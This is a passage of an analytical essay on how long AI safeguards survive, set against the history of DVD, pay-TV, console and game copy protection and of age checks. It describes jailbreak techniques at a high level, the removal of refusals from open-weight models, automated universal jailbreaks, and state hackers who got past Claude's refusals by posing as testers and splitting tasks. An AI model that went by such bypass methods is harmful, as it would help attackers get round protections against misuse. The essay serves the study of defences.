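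A model's answers can spread like a pirated film, and repairing the safeguard later will not recall them. The darknet argument therefore applies quite well to a document that would by itself enable mass harm. But someone working on a weapon for months will run into problems that nobody else has asked about, and the model will help with those only if the technique for bypassing its safeguards still works.

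Sharing a technique also brings it to the developer's attention. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) lists measures available to the developer of a closed model, including detecting misuse, revising safeguards, banning users and withdrawing the model. If a developer needs a week to find a public jailbreak and retrain its classifier, anyone can use the jailbreak during that week. An attacker who keeps it private may be able to use it for longer, but nobody else can use it. Game crackers don't face this trade-off, because a cracked copy keeps working however many people download it.

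Hosting a model lets its developer repair a safeguard, but some developers haven't done so. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes breaking one leading system's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public but still worked. The same task took over seven hours and a new technique on a system released six months apart from that one, which had no such public weakness. The stock phrase that Williams-King and colleagues say worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months is a milder case of the same neglect.

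Pay-television is the best historical guide to a long contest in which the defender could make repairs, because operators could send new instructions to subscribers' cards over the air. Anderson recalls that in the 1990s pirates would be selling clones of a new card within months of its release. Replacing every card cost several dollars per subscriber, too much to do more than once a year, so operators looked for cheaper repairs. One was to broadcast small programs that ran correctly on a genuine card but not on a clone. Another system arranged its keys in a branching tree so that the operator could shut out a single leaked card. The operator sent a new master key first to the half of the subscribers on the other branch, then to half of those remaining, and so on. Ten million subscribers can be halved only about 24 times before one is left, so fewer than fifty messages were enough.

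These repairs limited the damage but did not stop the piracy. By mid-1995 the main British satellite broadcaster, Sky, was still losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. The operators gained the advantage over the pirates only after they had built secret algorithms into the chips, hired some of the handful of laboratories that could still copy them, and pursued the main pirates in court. In the terms of the darknet argument, they had made capable attackers scarce. An AI developer starts from a better position in one respect, since its attackers never have a copy of the classifier to take apart.

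Repair is also limited because a patch may stop one technique but leave related ones working. After the 2007 leak, the disc consortium changed the key for future releases, but discs already sold stayed open. Someone published the new key within days of the first discs that used it, because the method of extracting keys from players still worked. Similarly, an AI classifier might learn to recognise one disguise for a forbidden request and miss the next. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Blocking jailbreaks one at a time is a poor defence if an attacker can generate new ones automatically.

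The developer can respond by blocking a whole family of techniques. A retrained classifier, such as the one Anthropic made for Fable 5, may do this if its training examples are varied enough, but a broader block also tends to catch more innocent requests. The developer can also watch for signs that someone is searching for a way through, since an automated attack presumably produces many blocked requests before one succeeds. Developers have to test either approach to find out how well it works. The history of DRM suggests testing whether a repair still holds against an attacker who knows about it and varies the method.

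### Open weights and the darknet

Publishing a model's weights removes nearly every advantage of hosting it. The developer loses the classifier and the monitoring and, as AISI notes, can no longer patch weaknesses. In the institute's tests, attacks on open-weight models were much faster than attacks on well-defended closed ones. They took about as long as attacks on less well-defended hosted systems, so hosting alone had given those systems little protection.

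Engineers have tried to train models so that their refusals are hard to remove, but AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) explains that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current versions of this training. The developer can stop offering a model for download, which slows its spread but does not recall the copies people already have.

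An open-weight release therefore meets the darknet's conditions much as a DVD did. Thousands of strangers receive the whole product, a few of them know how to remove the restriction, and the rest can download the altered version. Two attempts to count these altered models suggest how widely they now circulate.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few popular models account for most of the total, and only about 8% had more than 10,000. The most popular, with some 20 million downloads, was an early release by the French company Mistral that had little refusal training to remove, so the download total is a poor measure of demand for broken safeguards.

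10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a narrower definition and separated originals from copies. Between January 2024 and early March 2026 it found 3,471 original models from which somebody had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made to run on ordinary computers, or about 2.4 for each original. The copies are usually under a different account, so they remain available if the original is deleted. An AI classifier sorted the models, and the counts are of web pages, some of which may hold the same model.

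Removing refusals also takes less expertise than it used to. Until November 2025, it required some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then a programmer released a free tool that automated the job. The output of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. This extends the darknet argument, since one expert had now given everyone the means of breaking the protection as well as unprotected copies.

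10a Labs concludes that this copying makes the supply resistant to enforcement, but its own figures give some reason to doubt that. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Biddle and colleagues saw the same pattern in the file-sharing networks of 2002, where a tiny fraction of the computers supplied most of the files and made good targets for lawyers. Closing a few accounts would probably make altered models less convenient to find. But a determined person needs only one copy, and closing accounts wouldn't remove the copies on private machines.

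A count of models doesn't measure danger either. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, and 41% of the models and copies that 10a Labs catalogued have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good home computer. Among 1,643 applications built on such models, it classed 25% as plainly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, with general-purpose chatbots the largest group. Still, the altered models seem to be as unguarded as their makers intend. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reported that Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on them in a pilot benchmark.

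The most capable open-weight models are a more serious concern, and the gap between them and the best closed models has been narrowing. AISI found that through most of 2025, open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models that were 6 to 10 months older. By June 2026 the lag was 4 to 7 months, and the open-weight models' own safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. Even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model can therefore delay access to its hacking capabilities by only about half a year. The lag may differ for biology, which AISI did not measure in this study.

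### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Developers of open-weight models can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, a defence that no film studio could use. A studio must put the film on the disc because the film is what the customer is paying for, but few users of a language model need instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. If this works, anyone who removes the model's refusals will still get little dangerous information from it.

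For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI filtered texts relevant to biological threats out of a training dataset and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch. They then tried to put the knowledge back with further training. Safeguards that developers add after training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), which the University of Oxford (2025) equated to up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and bioweapons. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

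That is a large improvement, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool, so the method protects best where the information is hard to find. More capable models may also be able to infer some of the information left out of their training, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model is a weak test of that.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of model either. In October 2026 AISI published a study of filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn from biological data instead of ordinary prose. The study found the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A developer who relies on filtering therefore needs to know how the model scores at release and how much data and computing it would take to restore the missing ability.

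Hacking is harder to filter out than virology, because a model that writes and repairs software well already has much of the skill. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, was already strong at hacking. In a British and American government test reported by TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a computer network, compared with step 11 for the best open-weight model of June and 28.5 for the leading American models.

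*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the new model's training ahead of the planned release of its weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for K3. The removal doubled the model's failure rate but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3.

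The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is not quite a fair test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of additional training, so Moonshot could filter only the later training data, and anything K3 had already learned about hacking was presumably still there. A developer who filtered from the beginning might achieve more, but would have to train a new model. Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring the model's hacking ability and publishing the result, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called unusual for a model launch.

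Few people own the hardware to run K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, several hundred times as many as the models that hobbyists mostly alter. Anyone else has to rent servers or buy access from a company that could monitor its customers. A criminal group or a government with its own servers would avoid that monitoring. Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 4 November 2026. If someone who downloads them finds a cheap way to restore the missing 9.5 points, Moonshot can apply that discovery only to its next model.

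## Who attacks a safeguard, and why

How long a safeguard lasts depends partly on who wants to break it. The PlayStation 3's protection held for about four years, and one of the groups that defeated it said it lasted that long because skilled hackers had no reason to attack it. If that is right, a safeguard's long survival may be due more to attackers' lack of interest than to its strength.

### Linux on the PlayStation 3

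Sony launched the PlayStation 3 with an option called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux, a free operating system. Linux ran on top of a hypervisor that blocked its access to some of the hardware, but it was enough for most hobbyists. In December 2010, after Sony had removed the option, a group called fail0verflow showed how to run any software on the console. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported that the group gave the loss of Linux as its motive and said the console had gone unhacked for so long only because it allowed Linux. In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil went further and said he thought that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 might have been the first such system that nobody ever hacked.

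The order of events gives this theory only partial support.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | Sony launches the PlayStation 3 with OtherOS |
| September 2009 | Sony releases a slimmer model without OtherOS |
| January 2010 | George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone, breaks into the hypervisor |
| April 2010 | A Sony update removes OtherOS from existing consoles |
| August 2010 | A company announces PSJailbreak, a plug-in device that runs copied games |
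| December 2010 | fail0verflow presents its own break |

Hotz attacked the console three months before Sony's April update took Linux away from people who already had it, so the update can't have provoked him. Steil said the slim model had provoked him. Some of Steil's readers disagreed, and one said that Hotz had attacked the console simply because nobody else had managed it. The console's true lifetime, which bushing and colleagues put at twelve months, also makes sense only if it is counted from the release of the slim model. PSJailbreak appeared eleven months after that release, but only four months after the April update.

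Hotz ran his attack from Linux on an older console, so he needed OtherOS. Sony cited security concerns when it withdrew the feature. Linux had given hobbyists less reason to attack the console, but also a good place to attack it from. Some still wanted more than Sony allowed, and the group's timeline lists an exploit that let Linux users reach the graphics chip, which Sony had meant to keep from them.

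The best evidence for the theory is the mistake that fail0verflow found. Sony's method of signing approved software required a new random number each time, but Sony used the same one repeatedly. According to GamesIndustry.biz, this exposed the console so badly that Sony could hardly fix it without making existing games unplayable. If many capable people had been looking since 2006, they would probably have found such a basic error sooner. For the theory to hold, only the few owners who could have broken the console need to have wanted Linux.

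Steil also claimed that, with the partial exception of PSJailbreak, hackers had broken every device on his list to run Linux or hobbyist software, and that piracy was a side effect. Several readers found this laughable. One, who said he had developed such a hack, admitted adding anti-piracy measures mainly to protect himself legally. Another commenter, apparently Felix Domke, who had hacked the Xbox 360, replied that businesses usually arrive after a first break. He argued that few people will invest money in the search for a flaw, because nobody can tell in advance whether months of work will find one. Once a hobbyist has shown that a device can be broken, the investment becomes much safer.

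Five years later, in *Console Hacking 2015*, fail0verflow recalled that hobbyists had built a large and productive community around the Wii, with pirates "riding on the coattails". According to one of the group's 2010 slides, a million people used the hobbyists' main program, and there were 73 million consoles. For the PlayStation 3, the group had simply published its methods, and almost all the people who used them were pirates. For the Wii U, it asked for help with Linux before publishing anything, but nobody with the right experience came forward. Other people released their own methods, and piracy soon became one of the main uses.

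With the PlayStation 4, the group therefore decided to publish its work on Linux but not its methods of breaking in. It hoped to draw talented people towards work that was useless to pirates. It was also certain that others would publish ways to break in, so it did not expect withholding its own to protect Sony for long.

For AI safeguards, hobbyists' good intentions matter less than the techniques they publish. Someone who breaks a filter to write a horror story may publish a technique that a criminal can use. A developer can reduce that risk by allowing harmless uses, as Sony did for three years. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, it gave many honest biologists a reason to look for a way round the classifier. Narrowing the block presumably removed some of that motive, although a more permissive system may also provide more that an attacker can use.

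### Jailbreaking for fun, fame and fiction

Most people who jailbreak chatbots seem to resemble the console hobbyists. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), by Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski, draws on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, and some also worried about the harm the models might do. They relied heavily on one another's discoveries. Nobody could fully explain why a given trick worked, so they proceeded by trial and error, which the researchers compared to alchemy.

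The three researchers called all this "red teaming", although many of the people they studied had no commission from a developer. They also defined the activity as non-malicious. That fairly describes the people they met, but it isn't evidence that malicious jailbreakers are rare, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to agree to an interview about it.

Other users want something specific that a chatbot declines to write, such as erotic or violent fiction. Users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, petitioned the company to drop its filter on sexual content. Others object to limits on principle. Pliny the Liberator, the best-known jailbreaker of chatbots, described an intense dislike of prohibitions to the technology site VentureBeat in 2024. Pliny usually announces a success on social media soon after a new model appears, which also brings status. SecurityWeek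 reported in June 2026 that Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its launch.

Some people now attack safeguards for money too. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their protections against biological misuse. These bounties draw skilled people to safeguards that few of them would otherwise have had a reason to attack. Someone who wants a racier chatbot has no use for a pathogen recipe, and might never find out whether their technique also works against the biological protections.

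A small share of attackers invent most of the methods. For *Do Anything Now* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people in 131 communities had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Only 28 accounts had kept improving jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Most people who use a jailbreak therefore rely on someone else to keep developing them, much as most players of cracked games rely on a couple of crackers.

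### People who want to do serious harm

Someone who wants to kill many people has most of the hobbyists' problems without their advantages. Asking an online forum why a step isn't working would risk alerting the police, and so would recruiting an expert.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, shows how hard it is to carry out an attack with biological or chemical weapons, and how persistent a group can be in trying. It had thousands of followers and plenty of money, but only a small inner circle worked on weapons. Its members tried for years to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax and apparently infected nobody. The anthrax they sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a strain used to vaccinate animals and was practically harmless. They kept going and had more success with chemicals, killing 13 people in the underground attack.

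A group like that needs secrecy, and a chatbot would let it ask questions without confiding in another person, so the group would find one more useful than a hobbyist would. But if the developer monitors the model, the group's questions leave a record, as reading a textbook would not, and each failed jailbreak attempt makes discovery more likely.

Published reports of misuse cover only some real attackers, and nearly all of those were engaged in hacking, fraud or propaganda. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The same report described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. Both schemes offered a clear way to make money without needing the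 approval of a large community.

In November 2025 the company reported a more ambitious case, in which it had detected hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations around the world. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them. The hackers got past the model's refusals by posing as legitimate security testers and dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it identified them. Some outside security specialists complained that the report contained too little technical detail for anyone to check its claims.

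OpenAI's October 2025 report describes less inventive attackers, who mostly added AI to methods they already used and gained speed rather than new abilities. When the models refused openly malicious requests from one group of Russian-speaking malware developers, the developers asked for harmless-looking components and assembled them elsewhere. Like the hackers Anthropic caught, they didn't need the kind of universal jailbreak that testers look for.

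These reports cover only attackers whom a company noticed and chose to write about. More careful attackers may be missing, and so is everyone who uses an open-weight model at home. Still, the known cases show that governments and organised criminals attack safeguards on hosted models and will spend weeks or months on an operation. They can also replace an account that the developer has closed more easily than a lone extremist can.

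### Twenty attackers and ten thousand

A small number of serious attackers may fail where a crowd would almost certainly succeed. Suppose *N* people attack a safeguard, and each has the same independent chance *p* of breaking it. The chance that everyone fails is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Number of attackers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
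|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A crowd of thousands is realistic for a popular product. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models over one weekend at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Nobody knows how many people are trying to get help with mass-casualty weapons, so 20 is only an illustration. For an even chance that at least one of those 20 succeeds without help, each would need a *p* of about 3.4%, which is 34 times as high.

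If one of the 10,000 publishes a technique that also works on requests about weapons, the 20 only have to copy it. Their chance of success then rises from 2% to nearly 100%, although they are no more skilled than before. Biddle and colleagues described the same effect with files, where one expert's unprotected copy could serve everyone.

The benefit to the 20 depends on what the crowd has found. Many published jailbreaks unlock only mild content or stop working once the developer responds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that at least one published jailbreak unlocks answers to weapons questions and still works when the 20 try it. Their overall chance of success is then about 12%. If that 10% is instead 1%, their overall chance is 3%, barely higher than without the crowd. These figures support Anthropic's plan to keep jailbreaks narrow and shut down the broader ones quickly.

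Attackers do try to reuse methods that others have published. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers had copied publicly available jailbreaks, changed the final request and pasted them into its Gemini chatbot. Gemini refused, but the attempts were few and showed little effort, so they are better evidence of the hackers' habits than of what a determined group could achieve with a newer technique.

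The formula also assumes that each attacker's success is independent of the others', which is often untrue because they all face the same safeguard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safeguard has a flaw which one attacker in a hundred could find, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw anybody could find. The average attacker's chance of success is still one in a thousand. But the chance that at least one of 10,000 attackers succeeds is only about 10%, because 90% of the time there is no flaw to find. For 20 attackers the chance is 1.8%, close to what the formula gives. The formula can thus greatly exaggerate a large crowd's chance of success. If 10,000 people tried and failed, that would be good evidence that the safeguard is strong.

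Attackers also differ in ability. Davies said his expert testers had broken every system they tried, so for them *p* was far higher than one in a thousand. If one of the 20 attackers has an even chance of succeeding and the others remain at one in a thousand, the group's chance rises from 2% to about 51%. A state that can employ someone that skilled therefore doesn't need a large number of attackers.

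Persistence can also make up for small numbers. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, twenty people who each try 500 times are as likely to succeed as 10,000 people who each try once. In practice, one person's attempts tend to resemble one another, so later ones add less to the chance of success. On a hosted model, each attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice. Losing an account matters little to a hobbyist, but somebody planning an attack might lose far more.

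### When the finder keeps quiet

Weak attackers gain so much from borrowing techniques that a jailbreaker's decision about whether to publish can matter more than the discovery itself. In July 2026 Pliny, who had often announced successes in public, decided to withhold a technique. In the example above, withholding a broad technique would leave the 20 at their original 2%, unless someone else in the crowd found and published something similar. If ten people in the crowd can be expected to succeed, one person's restraint may only delay publication.

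Silence can also do harm, because a developer can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, and a criminal may find the same one independently. The safest course is usually to tell the developer privately. Barton-Cooper argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this is hard to do, because developers have inconsistent channels for such reports, confidentiality agreements that can prevent a researcher from ever publishing, and an incentive to play down the findings.

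Even looking for a jailbreak can be risky, because asking a model for harmful output breaks the developer's rules, and software companies often exclude jailbreaks when they promise legal protection to people who report security flaws. Barton-Cooper writes from experience as an independent researcher, so he knows the problem but also has an interest in better treatment. His argument fits the history of game consoles, where the most skilled attackers had their own reasons for attacking. A developer who treats all such people as enemies may receive fewer reports of weaknesses and still face as many attackers.

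### What a lawsuit can deter

Denuvo tried legal deterrence on 14 September 2026, when it sued voices38 in a federal court in California. It doesn't own the copyright in any of the games it protects, so it relied on the US law that forbids bypassing digital locks. Van der Sar believed this was the first time Denuvo had sued a cracker in a US court. The company asked for damages and for an order covering future games as well as the 26 it listed.

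About two weeks later, the suit apparently frightened DenuvOwO, one of the main groups behind the hypervisor bypasses, into breaking up, although the complaint did not name it. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, credits the group with bypasses for more than 60 games. A forum that had often been the first to carry the group's links was also alarmed. According to Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, it removed the links and banned some of the group's members, even though its servers are in Russia.

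The suit had less effect on its target, Voices38, who wrote on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal" and went on releasing cracks. Another group, RUNE, published a trial crack for *Assassin's Creed Mirage* that removed Denuvo and a second protection system together.

Denuvo did not know whom it was suing. In October the court allowed it to demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam. Van der Sar describes the results in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had only a deleted user name, and Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve produced records for seven accounts, but these contained seven email addresses, inconsistent billing names and connections to several countries. One account's player name changed to "[deleted]" on the day the court approved the demands. In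 late November Denuvo asked for 90 more days to find the defendant.

Legal action has more leverage over someone who can be identified. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the removal of a published method of attacking iPhones, in a lawsuit that accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets. Such an order can remove the original page, but whether it stops the method from spreading depends on how many people already have a copy.

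Legal pressure thus seems to work best on people who enjoy what they are doing but have a lot to lose. Many AI jailbreakers probably fit that description. If a developer threatened them with legal action, some would stop publishing, and dangerous attackers would have less to borrow. But the threat would also discourage people who might have reported a weakness. It would do little to deter someone already prepared to commit mass murder, and even less to deter foreign intelligence officers, who have little reason to fear a civil court in California.

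Developers of hosted AI models have one advantage over Denuvo. They can close an account without knowing its owner's name, while Denuvo needed court orders to learn anything about its opponent.

### Weak systems that nobody attacks

Many systems survive because attacking them isn't worth the trouble. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, of Microsoft Research, wrote *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though many are careless. They argued that a criminal who attacks a million people can't cheaply tailor the attack to each of them, so it has to make money on average across everyone attacked, including the people on whom it fails. They were replying to the assumption, common among security experts, that an attacker will find the weakest point in each person's defences.

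One of their examples is a bank customer whose password is the name of a dog. Some invented numbers show why that customer may be safe. Suppose one customer in a thousand has such a password and each account a thief opens yields $500. Attacking a million customers would bring in $500,000. If discovering each dog's name takes a dollar's worth of work, the thief would spend $1 million and lose half of it. The customer with the careless password is protected because the thief would also have to research 999 others whose dogs' names would be no use.

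An attack on a target is worthwhile only if the chance of success multiplied by the gain from success is greater than the cost of the attempt. Attackers had little to gain from cracking the GameCube, which helped protect it. The same may be true of a safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping with weapons, since the general public has almost nothing to gain from breaking it. Months without a public jailbreak of such a safeguard are therefore weaker evidence of strength than months without a crack for a popular game, unless someone has paid capable people to try.

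The theory was designed for criminals who want money from many victims, and it is less reassuring about attackers with other aims. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did not need their weapons to make a profit, and they kept funding the work through years of failure. For a government that wants one particular secret, *G* may be large enough to justify an attack with a very low chance of success.

Cheaper attacks could also expose systems that have so far been safe because attackers ignored them. If software could find each dog's name for ten cents, the thief in the example would make $400,000, even though nobody's password had changed. The extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 is some evidence of this, because one criminal using Claude attacked 17 organisations in a way that would normally have taken a team.

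## How quickly the public gets round chatbot filters, image filters and age checks

Far more people try to get past chatbot filters, image filters and age checks than try to crack copy protection, because a reworded sentence or a false date of birth may be enough. Somebody has usually succeeded within hours, days or weeks of launch. That doesn't mean most users do the same, and the figures on age checks show how large the gap between the first success and widespread evasion can be.

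### Jailbreaks that people pass around

People were already sharing jailbreaks, or ways round ChatGPT's refusals, in December 2022, within weeks of its launch. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest record of that first year. It covers 1,405 jailbreaks from 14 sources, including Reddit, the chat service Discord and websites where people trade prompts (the instructions users type). Almost four-fifths of the 803 accounts that shared them shared only one jailbreak each.

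The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording. Nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine jailbreaks and circulated for 42 days on average. The larger groups circulated for 208 days on average, presumably because people copied what worked and wrote variants of it.

A jailbreak can keep circulating after it stops working, so the team also tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups on three versions of GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free ChatGPT. They used 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules banned. The table shows the share each version answered.

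| Version of GPT-3.5 | Asked plainly | With an average jailbreak | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

Many of the forbidden questions needed no jailbreak. The March version answered 97% of questions about political lobbying and 80% of those about financial advice without one, so OpenAI had written rules on these subjects but hardly any filter. It answered only 5% of plain questions about illegal activity, but an average jailbreak raised that to 52%.

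By November the model answered fewer questions with an old jailbreak attached than without one. With a jailbreak attached, it even refused to add one and one. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. If so, the safeguard came after the June version, at least five months after the first of these jailbreaks appeared. Small changes of wording still got round it, raising the success of the most effective jailbreak from 48% to as much as 86%.

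More recent measurements show much lower success rates. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks that people shared online and found that those from Discord worked 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub, a code-sharing site, 1.3%. The two studies used different tests, so the drop from 69% doesn't measure progress exactly. A low average also offers less protection against someone who can try every jailbreak in the collection.

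*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that attempted jailbreaks in real chatbot conversations were no more complex than ordinary chat, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that toxic replies became rarer over time. It concludes that human ingenuity has reached a practical limit and that defenders are gaining the advantage. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since people may keep their jailbreaks simple because simple ones work. The automated technique that AISI announced seven months later also doesn't depend on ordinary users' ingenuity.

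### Image generators, and limits that nobody set

In August 2022 the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. It came with a filter that compared each finished picture with a list of sexual concepts and blacked out the matches. The filter ran as a separate step on the user's own computer, and within days people were explaining online how to skip it. Later that year Javier Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that the filter checked only for sexual content, so users could make violent pictures without bypassing it.

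A forbidden picture can appear because someone got past a working filter or because the company never built one. News reports often don't distinguish between these cases, but only the first is evidence of how long filters last.

Users got past an image filter to make some of the pornographic images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's free image generator, among other tools, and reworded their requests to avoid its filter. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them further back, to a message board where users had made a game of beating such filters. One post on X drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X took it down. Microsoft then strengthened its filter. Nobody knows when someone first got past it, so we can't tell how long it took to crack, but the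 episode shows that a few successes can reach an enormous audience before a filter is repaired.

When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, users immediately filled it with well-known cartoon characters. OpenAI allowed these characters unless the copyright owner objected, so users didn't have to bypass a safeguard. Three days after the launch, OpenAI promised copyright owners more control. It also allowed videos of dead public figures, and stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. only in mid-October, after his estate complained about disrespectful videos.

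Sora did, however, have a technical limit that was meant to block videos of living people without their consent. Reality Defender, a company that sells tools for detecting faked videos, said it had got past this limit within 24 hours. Within about a week, websites were also offering to remove the watermark that identified Sora's videos as artificial.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, caused the largest scandal of this kind, mostly because it lacked a limit. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and it often did so in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI, Grok's developer, already had a written policy banning pornographic depictions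 of real people, but users could get many of these pictures just by asking.

In January 2026, xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying customers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok and still got sexualised pictures in most of their attempts. Their results are evidence of a weak filter, while the three million earlier sexualised pictures are better evidence of what happens when there is no filter.

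### Britain's age checks

Since 25 July 2025, British law has required pornography sites, and some other services with material harmful to children, to use stronger age checks than asking for a date of birth. Most estimate the user's age from a selfie or compare the user's face with an identity document. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the law, counted more than 69 million checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the first half (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026).

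People found ways round the checks within days. Some showed online that at least one selfie check would accept an artificial face. Others used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a person in Britain appear to be in another country. According to BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey report for the British government, daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November. That is roughly a fifth above the starting level. Nobody knows how many of the extra users were children.

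Yet traffic to the main pornography sites also dropped sharply, as The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported in 2025. Ofcom later found that visits fell steeply at sites that had introduced checks, while average visits to sites that never did stayed about level. Some of the missing visitors were probably using VPNs and no longer counted as British. Others had moved to sites without checks. Ten of these 17 sites gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

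Ofcom measured children's visits more directly, by recording which sites a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds opened on their phones, tablets and computers between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% opened a pornography site. Half of those children opened only sites with age checks, and 87% of all the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they reached an age check. The other half, 4% of the panel, opened at least one site that showed pornography without checking ages.

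Some children were persistent. When Ofcom studied one 14-year-old boy before the law took effect, he had visited one pornography site. Afterwards he visited 25. Ofcom concluded that good checks worked on the sites that used them but not yet across the whole sector.

Surveys give higher figures for evasion, mainly because they cover every kind of check. In May 2026, BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 and found that 39% had got round an age check at some point, 14% had tried and failed, and 47% had never tried. Most of the successes were against checks that only require a birthday or a ticked box. Among children who had passed themselves off as someone older, 11% had used a relative's identity document and 6% had used a disguise or an altered image.

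Fewer children changed their apparent location to get round age checks than the rush to VPNs might suggest. BMG Research found that 10% of all the children it surveyed had used a tool to do this. Ofcom found in a separate survey that 5% had used a VPN for age-restricted material or features in the previous six months. Children may not admit to this, but even if the true figures were twice as high, most children would not be using a method that takes minutes to set up and that most of them have heard of.

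More children avoided age checks than got past them. BMG Research found that 37% had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check. People can avoid a filter in the same way if a rival service offers the same thing without one.

### Australia's missing checks

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the big social networks to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. By mid-December the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The total is for accounts rather than children, and includes some inactive ones.

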